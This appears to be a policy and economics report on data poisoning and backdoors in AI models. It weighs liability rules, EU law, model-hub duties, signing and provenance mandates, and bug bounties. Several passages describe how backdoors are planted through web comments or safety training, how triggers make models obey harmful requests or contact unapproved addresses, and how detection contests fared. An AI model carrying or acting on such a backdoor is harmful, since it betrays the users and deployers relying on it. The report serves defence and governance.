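The rule fails when security depends on the weakest link. Suppose two suppliers contribute to one dataset and the law makes the first pay for every failure, including the second's losses. The second has no reason to be careful, and the first gains nothing from being more careful than the second. Varian shows that a standard of due care works better. Under that standard, a party pays for a failure only if it took less care than required. If one party meets the standard, the other's best choice is to meet it too.

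Such a standard works only if someone can choose the right level and check whether a party reached it. That is easy for some duties, such as publishing hashes or limiting an agent to approved websites. It is much harder for a duty to filter out poison, because nobody knows what share of the poison a filter will catch in an attack they haven't seen. A regulator could require developers to run a filter, but could hardly require them to catch 95% of all poison.

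The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls for defences across the whole AI supply chain, including vetting data sources, validating the data and probably monitoring what the model does. Defence by one party may not be enough. For example, if an attacker plants a backdoor through web comments, the curator may see only an ordinary-looking comment, and the developer may have no clean earlier model for comparison. The deployer can see when an agent tries to contact an unapproved address, but can't find the comment that taught it to do so.

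Spreading duties out also reduces the danger that Laufer and colleagues describe, in which a developer leaves safety to the companies downstream. But the checks still need to be of different kinds. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. If the curator, developer and hub all use the same language model to look for poison, their three checks may protect little better than one.

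Some of the most useful work would also fall on parties with little money or little to lose. A volunteer who had to spend $750,000 on screening a dataset would probably stop publishing it. A large developer might pay for the screening but keep the cleaned data private to stay ahead of competitors. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat the infrastructure for verifying AI as a public good, and Tsoy suggests subsidising the provider's safety work, partly through taxes on the companies that benefit. A similar charge on the developers who use a public corpus could pay for one shared screening and leave the result free for everyone else.

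## Making model hubs, developers and deployers liable

The law can give model hubs and dataset curators a reason to prevent harm, which they may otherwise lack even when they could prevent it most cheaply. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) sets out four options: safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong, liability for damage afterwards, compulsory disclosure, and duties for intermediaries that could stop someone else's wrongdoing.

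### Moore's four options

Moore notes that safety rules work badly when the regulator doesn't know how much harm to expect or what the minimum standard should be. Both problems apply to poisoning, since nobody knows how common backdoors are or how many a given filter would catch. US banking regulators avoided a similar problem by requiring procedures, such as a written security programme, instead of particular technology, but Moore calls security driven by this kind of compliance "at best a qualified failure".

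Liability deters less when courts don't always hold the responsible company liable, or when the company can't pay in full. Moore is also wary of making software developers liable for every flaw, because this would slow innovation and discourage volunteers, and because even careful companies release software with bugs. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues instead that the difficulty of writing software with few bugs is a reason for liability. Moore cites legal scholars who found that safety rules and liability work best together.

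Requiring disclosure is a lighter form of regulation. After US states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, researchers found a small but statistically significant fall in identity fraud. But a developer may never notice a backdoor, in which case it can't disclose it.

Duties for intermediaries make sense when wrongdoers are out of the law's reach or too poor to pay damages, and the intermediaries are well placed to stop them. In 2006, for example, Congress required payment companies to block internet gambling transactions. Moore considers this effective because gambling sites can't operate without card payments.

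### How liability changes spending

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under notice-and-takedown, a host pays only if it leaves harmful material online after learning about it.

The developer in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example can show how these rules affect spending. A successful backdoor would cost it $5 million and everyone else $495 million. Under strict liability, the loss it counts is

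own loss + θ·δ·H

where θ is the chance that victims trace the harm to the developer and win in court, δ is the present value of a dollar paid later, and H is the harm to others that the developer has the money to pay for. The figures below are illustrative and use the same formula for risk as before.

| Situation | Loss the developer counts | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $5 million | $21,600 |
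| Strict liability, always paid at once and in full | $500 million | $306,000 |
| Victims win one case in ten | $54.5 million | $94,400 |
| Payment comes five years later, discounted at 10% a year | $312 million | $240,000 |
| The developer has only $20 million to lose | $20 million | $53,200 |
| All three problems together | $5.9 million | $24,400 |

When all three problems are present, strict liability raises spending by less than $3,000. Poisoning probably involves at least the problem in the third row, because a victim has to show that the model had a backdoor and that the backdoor caused the harm.

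A negligence rule can work better when victims rarely win, because a developer that meets the standard avoids liability. Suppose the law requires the developer to spend $306,000. Complying costs about $309,000, including the developer's own remaining risk. Breaking the rule costs far more if victims win every case, but if they win only one in ten, the developer can spend $94,400 and accept the risk for a total of about $199,000, so it breaks the rule. On these figures, it complies once victims win about a quarter of cases. By the same calculation, a developer with less than about $128 million to lose would ignore the standard even if victims always won.

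Negligence law fails to give developers a legal reason to do more than the standard of care requires. If the standard is a filter that attackers have learned to evade, a developer can keep using it and owe no damages for attacks that get past it.

Notice-and-takedown gives a hub almost no reason to look for hidden backdoors, because the hub becomes liable only when it learns of one. The rule works better for visible malware, but hubs often remove the malware only after people have downloaded it, as happened on Hugging Face in November 2026.

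Delay weakens all of these rules, as it does penalties for attackers, and a company may have closed before anyone can sue it. Some discounting of later payments is reasonable, since society also cares more about harm now than later. But a start-up that expects to be sold within three years may completely ignore harm that would occur after the sale.

Mandatory insurance could help when defendants can't pay. But Moore explains that insurers avoid risks that strike many customers at once, or charge so much that companies don't buy cover. A poisoned public dataset could affect dozens of developers at once.

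### Formal models of software liability

Full liability can also lead a company to spend money on the wrong things. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a software company that can spend on preventing attacks and on finding bugs after release. When the company announces a bug, customers can protect themselves, but at their own expense. The company ignores that expense, so under full liability it spends too much on finding bugs and too little on preventing attacks.

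As an invented AI example, suppose a developer could search a released model for a trigger and warn 1,000 customers. Each would spend $3,000 to replace the model and avoid $4,000 of expected damage, so society would gain $1 million before counting the cost of the search. But a developer fined the full amount of its customers' damage would save $4 million by warning them, so it would spend up to $4 million on a search worth only $1 million to society. If the fine were a quarter of the damage, the developer would save $1 million, the same as society's gain.

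Lam finds that the best policy combines a minimum standard for prevention with partial liability for the damage. Without the standard, no level of liability is enough. Full liability would work alone if it also covered what customers spend on protecting themselves, but courts rarely award that. Lam assumes that courts can see how much everyone has invested and that attackers don't choose their targets strategically. Both assumptions are doubtful for poisoning, so the result is stronger support for combining a standard with liability than for any particular share of liability.

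*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making the vendor pay for customers' losses, making it pay the cost of installing patches, and setting a security standard. Liability for losses did not improve overall welfare in the short run. Standards could do better than both kinds of liability if "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch, were rare enough. If zero-day attacks were common and patching wasn't too expensive, making the vendor pay part of the patching costs was best.

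A backdoor is like a zero-day flaw in that the attacker knows about it before the developer does. This similarity is a reason to make developers pay part of the cost of replacing or retraining a poisoned model. However, a software vendor can usually patch a flaw once it knows about it, whereas a developer that finds one trigger may not know whether there are others.

### The EU's new product liability rules

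The most important new law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them.

Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes its law, victims there must generally rely on existing national law, because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another.

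The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes recitals that explain how to read the law. They treat AI providers as manufacturers, whether customers download the software or use it online, but exclude information from the definition of a product. A dataset is therefore probably not a product, and a developer could try to argue the same about a file containing only a model's parameters.

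Several provisions would help someone harmed by a poisoned model:

- An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.
- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
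- A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

These provisions raise θ, but only for some kinds of harm. Under the directive, people but not companies can claim for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. If a backdoored agent wipes somebody's family photographs, for example, they can claim the cost of recovering them. Individuals can't claim for financial loss alone. If the victims in the example were businesses, most of the $500 million would probably fall outside the directive.

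A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence suits a well-hidden backdoor, but it fails if detection was possible, even if the developer could not afford it. Each newly published test for backdoors makes the defence harder to use. The relevant knowledge includes whatever researchers learn while the developer can still update the model. Member states may keep existing national rules that exclude this defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

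Fine-tuners can become liable as manufacturers if they substantially change a model outside the original developer's control and then supply it commercially. They avoid liability if they prove that the defect is in a part they didn't affect. This is easy to prove after replacing a car door, but hard after fine-tuning a neural network, because fine-tuning may slightly change billions of parameters.

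Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Putting it on an open repository doesn't count as commercial by itself, but charging for it or requiring personal data for most purposes does. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the company is liable instead of the model's makers, so it has a reason to check what it downloads.

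Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Most models stay in use for much less than ten years, so lost evidence is likely to be a bigger problem than the deadline.

### Safety and reporting rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A backdoor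 that attackers are using would plausibly count as such a flaw. Most of the act's other duties start in December 2027. The act generally does not cover software that runs purely as an online service.

The act has lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, they must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. According to the act's recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it on the market, so a hub avoids a supplier's duties for most uploads.

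Only the EU's AI Act deals with data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a later package of amendments delayed a core part of the act. The Commission's proposal for the package allowed delays until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Article 15 therefore probably won't bind anyone before December 2027.

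Once it does, the article could also make it easier to claim compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A developer of a high-risk system that had taken no steps against poisoning would then have to prove that its product wasn't defective.

Businesses lost a possible route to compensation when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to get evidence and to link the fault to the harm. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped companies as well as individuals. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is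 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who supports new rules.

### Hosts and others outside the rules

Hubs have a separate protection in the EU's Digital Services Act. A host isn't liable for illegal material that users upload if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. Member states can't require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host doesn't lose its protection just because it searches for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith.

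The Product Liability Directive leaves this protection in place for platforms that act only as intermediaries. A platform can be liable like a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders and makes a product look like its own or one sold under its control. Even then, it can avoid liability by promptly naming a responsible company in the EU. A free download from a stranger's account doesn't fit the conditions for liability well.

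In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected hosts from most liability for users' content since 1996. Moore explains that before then, providers were reluctant to moderate posts because they feared it would make them responsible for everything their users wrote. Copyright law, by contrast, protects hosts only if they remove material when the owner complains. It isn't settled how far Section 230 would protect a hub that distributed a harmful model, since a model is also working software.

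The main gaps in the EU rules involve free material and losses to businesses.

| Party | Position in the EU in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Website owner | No clear duty to protect developers whose crawlers copy a poisoned comment |
| Curator of a free dataset | Probably outside product liability |
| Volunteer who publishes a free model | Exempt if there is no commercial activity |
| Model hub | Protected as a host until it learns of the problem |
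| Company that sells a model, or a product containing one | Strictly liable to individuals for the listed kinds of harm |
| Company that uses a model in its own business | Mostly governed by contract and negligence law, and unable to claim its own losses under the directive |

### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face's existing checks illustrate what hub liability would mean in practice. According to its documentation, the site scans uploads with antivirus software, checks files in the risky pickle format for suspicious code, looks for leaked passwords, and displays results from outside security companies. These checks look for harmful code and exposed secrets but don't test for behaviour that a model learned in training.

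Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker found that the site had enforced this policy unevenly. In early October it removed a model whose creator openly marketed it for cyberattacks, but it left up other models by the same creator and similar ones by other people. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about the difference. These models weren't poisoned, but the uneven enforcement suggests that the site would also have trouble consistently applying a vague duty to remove "dangerous" models.

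Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. He also said Nvidia could improve safety and model evaluation, but did not commit in the announcement to looking for backdoors or compensating users.

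Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulatory clearance. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

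### The case for making hubs liable

Model hubs meet most of the conditions for intermediary liability. Attackers are hard to trace, and a hub that checks a model once protects everyone who downloads it later. Based on the earlier figures, checking the 10,000 most popular fine-tuned models would cost about $66,500.

Hugging Face could also afford to compensate victims. A volunteer who publishes a poisoned model may have no assets, whereas the hub's sale price is about 26 times the $500 million loss in the example. Nvidia has far more money, but a parent company usually isn't responsible for its subsidiary's debts, so if Hugging Face remains a separate company, victims might be able to claim only against its own assets unless the law provides otherwise.

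Liability would also give the hub a reason to develop better tests. Under present rules, a hub that invented a reliable way to find learned backdoors would protect millions of people but gain little itself.

### The case against

With the tests available now, full liability would be expensive for legitimate users. If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, about four in five of the models that Bulut's comparison of outputs flags would be clean. Investigating each flagged model would cost $300 at the earlier rates. A hub that earns $5 from hosting a model would rather delete it than pay for an investigation, even if the model is worth $1,000 to its users.

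Deleting flagged models leaves up any backdoored models that the test misses. A fully liable hub would have to pay for the harm those models cause, however carefully it had checked. If it couldn't improve the test, it could reduce these payments only by hosting fewer models or charging for uploads. Students and small research groups would probably lose access first.

Attackers and users can also go elsewhere. An attacker doesn't need Hugging Face the way a gambling site needs card payments, and one of November's malicious files stayed available on another site after it was removed from Hugging Face. Suppose a hub's checks prevent 60% of the harm to its users. If stricter liability raised this to 80% but sent 30% of downloads to a site that checks nothing, only 56% of the harm would be prevented overall (80% of the remaining 70%), leaving users less safe than before.

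Nvidia's ownership would add a conflict of interest. The company has published more than 500 models on the hub and competes with some of the other developers there. If the hub could cite its own legal risk as the reason for removing a rival's model, regulators would find it hard to tell whether it was being cautious or trying to hurt a competitor.

### Full liability or a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect a hub from liability if it ran specified checks. The checks might include scanning files for malware, comparing chat templates with the originals, and testing popular fine-tuned models for backdoors. The hub might also have to investigate before removing a flagged model, give the publisher a chance to appeal, and warn everyone who had downloaded a model that proved harmful.

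The table compares the two rules for a hub with 3.27 million models, assuming that poisoned models would cause $30 million of harm a year without checks, that testing prevents half of that harm, and that each of the roughly 13,600 clean models flagged is worth $1,000 to its users. All the figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Cost of checks | Remaining harm | Value lost with clean models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
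| No duty to check | $0 | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Full liability, with flagged models deleted | $0.3 million | $15 million | $13.6 million | $28.9 million |
| Safe harbour, with flagged models investigated | $5 million | $15 million | $0 | $20 million |

The total excludes compensation because it moves money from the hub to the victims without changing the harm. On these numbers, the safe harbour is clearly better. But full liability would be better if it led the hub to invent a test that cut the remaining harm to less than about $6 million at little extra cost. The choice therefore depends largely on whether hubs can develop tests that are much better and harder to evade.

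Liability may work better if it varies with the threat. Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes a proposal by Dempsey that divides software flaws into those a vendor should have found, those it couldn't reasonably have found, and those in between. Known malware in a model file belongs in the first group, and a hub that skipped a routine scan for it has little excuse. A well-hidden learned backdoor belongs in the second. A backdoor that a 9-cent comparison would reveal falls in between and is the best candidate for a safe harbour.

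Lam's result suggests keeping some liability even for a hub that runs the checks, perhaps a small share of the damage up to a fixed limit, so that the hub still gains from improving its tests. A regulator would need to update the list of checks often, since attackers can read it. Publishing the criteria and applying them to Nvidia's own models would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for removing a competitor.

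A safe harbour leaves some victims without compensation. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that improving security and compensating victims often require different rules. Under the Product Liability Directive, member states may set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate people who suffer harm covered by the directive but have nobody to hold liable. A small levy on large hubs and commercial developers could fund such a scheme, though businesses with purely financial losses would still need a separate one.

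In Europe, a safe harbour would have no effect unless lawmakers changed the hosting rules, which already give hubs most of the same protection without requiring the checks. Lawmakers would also have to avoid imposing general monitoring, which the Digital Services Act forbids. Requiring tests only for widely downloaded models might help with that, and would focus testing where a missed backdoor could reach the most people.

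## Provenance mandates and bounties

Liability works only if someone can show where a model came from and what went into it. Provenance, a checkable record of both, would make that easier, and governments could require developers and hubs to keep it. Governments and companies could also pay outsiders to look for poison that the records don't reveal.

### How publishers sign a model

Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed in May 2025 that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a free service that programmers already use to sign software. A publisher would:

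1. Compute a hash of the model's files.
2. Log in through an existing account, such as one with Google or Microsoft, and get a certificate that ties the account to a temporary signing key. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
3. Sign the hash, after which the key has no further use.
4. Send the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
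5. Upload the signature, the certificate and a proof of the log entry alongside the model.

Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the downloaded files and checks the result against the signature, the signer's identity and the proof. Publishers have no long-lived key for an attacker to steal, and they can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

Signing a model costs very little. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the researchers hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds, the 70-billion-parameter version in under three minutes, and the 405-billion one in 32 minutes. At an illustrative $6 an hour, even the largest costs only about $3.20. For the larger models, nearly all of that time is spent on hashing, which users have to repeat to check the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that hashing a model while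 it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards adds up to 53%. Every changed version needs a new hash and signature, so companies that often modify their models pay repeatedly.

### Getting people to sign and check

Few publishers sign their work voluntarily. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that publishers signed only 0.1% of their changes to Hugging Face models in 2023, and that only 23.9% of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a site for Java software that requires signatures, the share signed was 97.1%. For code in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that famous attacks, such as the 2020 SolarWinds attack, had led more people to sign.

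Requiring signatures gets publishers to sign, but not necessarily to sign correctly. Only about 73% of Maven Central's signatures from 2023 were valid, and most of the rest failed because keys had expired or were missing. Docker Hub, a site for packaged software that has its own signing tool, had no invalid signatures, but publishers signed only 1% of what they uploaded. The best policy is therefore probably to require signatures and have the hub create them automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which publishers uploaded models as usual and the hub signed them in the background. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue.

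Signatures also offer no protection unless someone checks them. Kliukovkin notes that companies still have to set up this check themselves for when their servers download a model, and has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used system for running models.

### A gate that checks claims

Besides files, publishers can sign attestations, which are statements about matters such as how a model was made or which tests it passed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks these statements before a company fine-tunes or deploys a model. The publisher would list the model's datasets, code and software versions, its security scan results, and the permissions it needs.

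The gate rejects file formats that can run code when loaded, verifies any signatures and statements, and scans the files. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor the model as it runs. It then admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons. An unsigned model in a risky format would stay in quarantine until, for instance, the publisher repackaged it.

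*Attesting LLM Pipelines* acknowledges that subtle backdoors can get through, and does not yet measure delays or false alarms. The labour might cost more than the computing. If a company brought in 100 models a year, quarantined 30, and took two hours to examine each quarantined model at $75 an hour, it would spend $4,500 a year on labour.

### Swapped files, poisoned pages and dishonest publishers

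Signing works best against someone who breaks into a hub and replaces a good model with a poisoned one. The new file doesn't match the signed hash, so any user who checks will reject it. But an attacker who has also taken over the publisher's account can sign the replacement. The publisher then has to notice the unexpected entry in the log.

The protection also covers only the file the publisher signed. Many people run compressed copies made by someone else, often in the GGUF format that attackers used in November 2026. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to rebuild the file and confirm that it came from the original model.

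The missing details may be easy to supply. Working with four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit once they also had a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe. A mandate could require publishers to record both. Rebuilding the files would then expose tampering during compression, but not a backdoor in the original model, which compression would copy even without tampering.

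A poisoned web page can pass every provenance check because the curator's record of the page and the developer's signed statement about the dataset are both true. The record helps only after someone finds the trigger, when it can show where the poison came from.

Dishonest publishers can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, suggests that users stop trusting anyone who signs a false claim. Losing that trust would hurt an established company, but an attacker can open a new account for free. Mithril Security could have validly signed its altered model under the name "EleuterAI", and a user would have had to notice the missing "h" to tell it apart from EleutherAI.

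CoSAI also states that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if a model fails. This is wrong, at least in the EU, where the new product liability rules apply no matter how carefully a company documented its model. A signature might even help a victim prove who made the model.

A dishonest developer could also leave the poisoned data out of the record. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, a short code published with the model, that lets the developer later prove whether a particular document was in the recorded dataset without revealing the rest. Computing one for 100 million entries took 96 seconds. But the developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. To rule this out, the developer would have to show the data to a trusted auditor or train on special hardware that certifies what it processed. Mathematical proofs could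 also work in principle, but nobody has made them practical for large models.

### What developers must disclose now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The paper found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. More may have appeared since enforcement began.

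In the official template, developers list the public datasets they used, describe the private ones, and list websites they scraped. According to PYMNTS, the website list has to cover only the top 10% of domain names by amount of data, or 5% for small and medium-sized companies.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to provide a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must describe where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in court. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes the company's argument that disclosure would "eviscerate" trade secrets. In March, a judge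 refused to suspend the law for xAI during the case. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal on 18 November, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

Neither law requires enough detail to trace poison. If an attacker posts a poisoned comment on a small gardening site, the EU summary can leave the site out. Even if the summary lists the site, it doesn't show which pages the developer used or when the developer copied them. A Californian summary may give only the name of the dataset. If researchers found poison in a well-known public dataset, the summaries would be more useful, because they could show which developers had used it.

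Voluntary records on model hubs are sparse too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models named their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the others have no base model, but a hub can't easily run the 9-cent comparison on a fine-tuned model that doesn't name its base.

More detailed public lists would also show attackers which websites to target. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers above a certain size disclose their full datasets to a government auditor instead. The auditor would need considerable expertise, and good security because its copies of the datasets would be worth stealing. Some governments would also have to decide which body does the auditing. *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* (Sackley)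 points out that Britain has no standard for a trusted training dataset and no single body responsible for data integrity.

### Who would pay for a stricter mandate

To trace poison, a developer would need the address, date and hash of every document, and ideally a copy of the text. The table estimates the cost for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. All figures are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
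|---|---|---|
| Records of 6 billion documents | 100 bytes each, at 2 cents per gigabyte a month | $144 |
| Copy of the text | 40 terabytes at the same price | $9,600 |
| Engineering | 1,000 hours at $75 | $75,000 |
| Outside audit | Fixed fee | $100,000 |
| Total | | about $185,000 |

Most of this cost is labour, which doesn't fall much for a smaller dataset. The total is about 3% of the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, but nearly four times the cost of a $50,000 university training run. A commercial developer could pass some of the cost on to customers, while a group that gives its models away would have to find the money or stop publishing.

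Hausenloy and colleagues would initially exempt developers whose training costs fall below a threshold. Another option is to let small developers cite the records of a public dataset's curator and document only what they add. Curators of popular datasets would then need funding, from the public budget or a levy, because exempting them would leave a gap in the records of every developer who used their data.

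### Raising attackers' costs and speeding up clean-up

Better records deter attackers whom investigators can identify. For example, a dishonest annotator might expect to gain $500 from planting poison and to lose $10,000 if caught. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $100, so the attack is profitable. If the developer records who wrote each example and the chance rises to 10%, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the attack is no longer profitable.

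Provenance records do much less against people who post web comments from throwaway accounts. Developers could use ownership records to exclude websites that have recently changed hands, which would force an attacker to hold a domain for longer. Lapsed domains are cheap, so this would add little to the attacker's costs, but it would delay the attack.

The larger benefit may come after somebody finds a backdoor. Suppose a developer withdraws a poisoned model, and each day without it costs users $100,000. If good records cut the time to find and remove the poison from 30 days to five, they save users $2.5 million. The expected savings from faster clean-up alone exceed the records' first-year cost of $185,000 if the chance of such an incident is above about 7% a year. In later years, when there is no engineering cost, the threshold falls to about 4%. The developer may not count the users' losses,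 which is one argument for a mandate.

### How a bounty changes a finder's choice

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. Someone who finds one and cares mainly about money will report it rather than sell it if

a·R + V > b·S − q·F

where a is the chance that the company accepts the report, R the reward, V the value of public credit, b the chance of finding a buyer who pays, and S the sale price. As before, q is the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Suppose a reward of $5,000 has a 50% chance of acceptance and the credit is worth $1,000, so reporting is worth $3,500. A 10% chance of selling for $50,000, less a 2% chance of a $50,000 penalty, is worth $4,000. The finder sells, but would report if the reward were $7,000.

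Evidence from software suggests that bounties are good value but raising them has a limited effect. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covered three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $1,200 and $3,000 per report. Those reports accounted for about a quarter of the flaws each company fixed and announced. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate that a 10% higher reward brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Many participants seem to want experience or reputation more than money.

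The choice between reporting and selling a discovery matters most when someone finds a way to get material into a developer's training data, since any attacker could use that method. A trigger that someone else planted may have little resale value, because the backdoor may send stolen data only to that person. A bounty for existing backdoors therefore mainly has to persuade people to look for them.

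### AI bounties and trojan contests

Some companies accept reports of poisoning in their own products. Google's 2023 criteria covered backdoors and manipulated training data, but only where the model's output could change a victim's account or data. In 2025 Google opened a separate AI programme with rewards of up to $30,000. Microsoft includes data poisoning in its severity guide for AI flaws, and it pays up to $30,000 through its bounty for the Copilot assistant. The bounty site huntr has offered up to a few thousand dollars for flaws in model file formats, such as those that let a file run code when loaded. None of these programmes offers a standing reward for finding a learned backdoor in a third party's open-weight model.

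Contests have tested whether outsiders could find such backdoors, with mixed results. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers planted many triggers in language models and told the teams what output each one produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best methods had a recall of only about 16%, no better than guessing sentences similar to the example triggers. Teams easily found other strings that nobody had planted but that produced the same outputs.

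People searching for backdoors did better in a 2024 contest that Rando, Croce and colleagues describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers poisoned the safety training of five versions of one model, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The leading teams found triggers that worked nearly as well as the planted ones. Some compared the five models to see which words each had learned to treat differently. A bounty hunter would rarely have five related models, or know in advance that every one had a backdoor.

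### Proving a find and paying for it

The extra strings in the 2023 contest would be a problem for a bounty programme too, because a jailbreak can look just like a planted trigger. The programme could require finders to show that a string works on the suspect model but not on the original model it was derived from. This is reasonable evidence of planting, though ordinary fine-tuning can also create new weaknesses. If the original model isn't available, the programme could instead pay for any short string that reliably causes serious harm, whether or not anyone planted it. Those claims would be easier to judge, but most of the payments would go to jailbreaks.

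Weak reports also cost money to reject. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many poor reports written with AI. If a backdoor programme received 100 reports, five of them genuine, and spent four hours on each at $75 an hour, the reviews would cost $30,000 before any rewards. A small deposit, returned to anyone who reports in good faith, might discourage careless submissions.

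When a dataset's curator has moved on, nobody is left to pay the reward or fix the problem. Companies have faced this with free software, and since 2013 some have pooled money for rewards through the Internet Bug Bounty. In 2019 the European Commission also funded rewards for flaws in more than a dozen open-source programs. If 50 developers who train on an abandoned dataset each paid $10,000, they would have a $500,000 fund, but each would prefer the other 49 to pay. The fund would also have to pay someone to publish a corrected copy.

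Worse, people could plant backdoors in order to report them. Uploading a backdoored model costs $3 to $5. If a $5,000 bounty has a 50% chance of paying out, the expected reward is about 500 times that cost. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, deterring this would take a penalty of about $25,000. Paying only for backdoors found in popular models wouldn't be enough, since attackers may be able to fake downloads.

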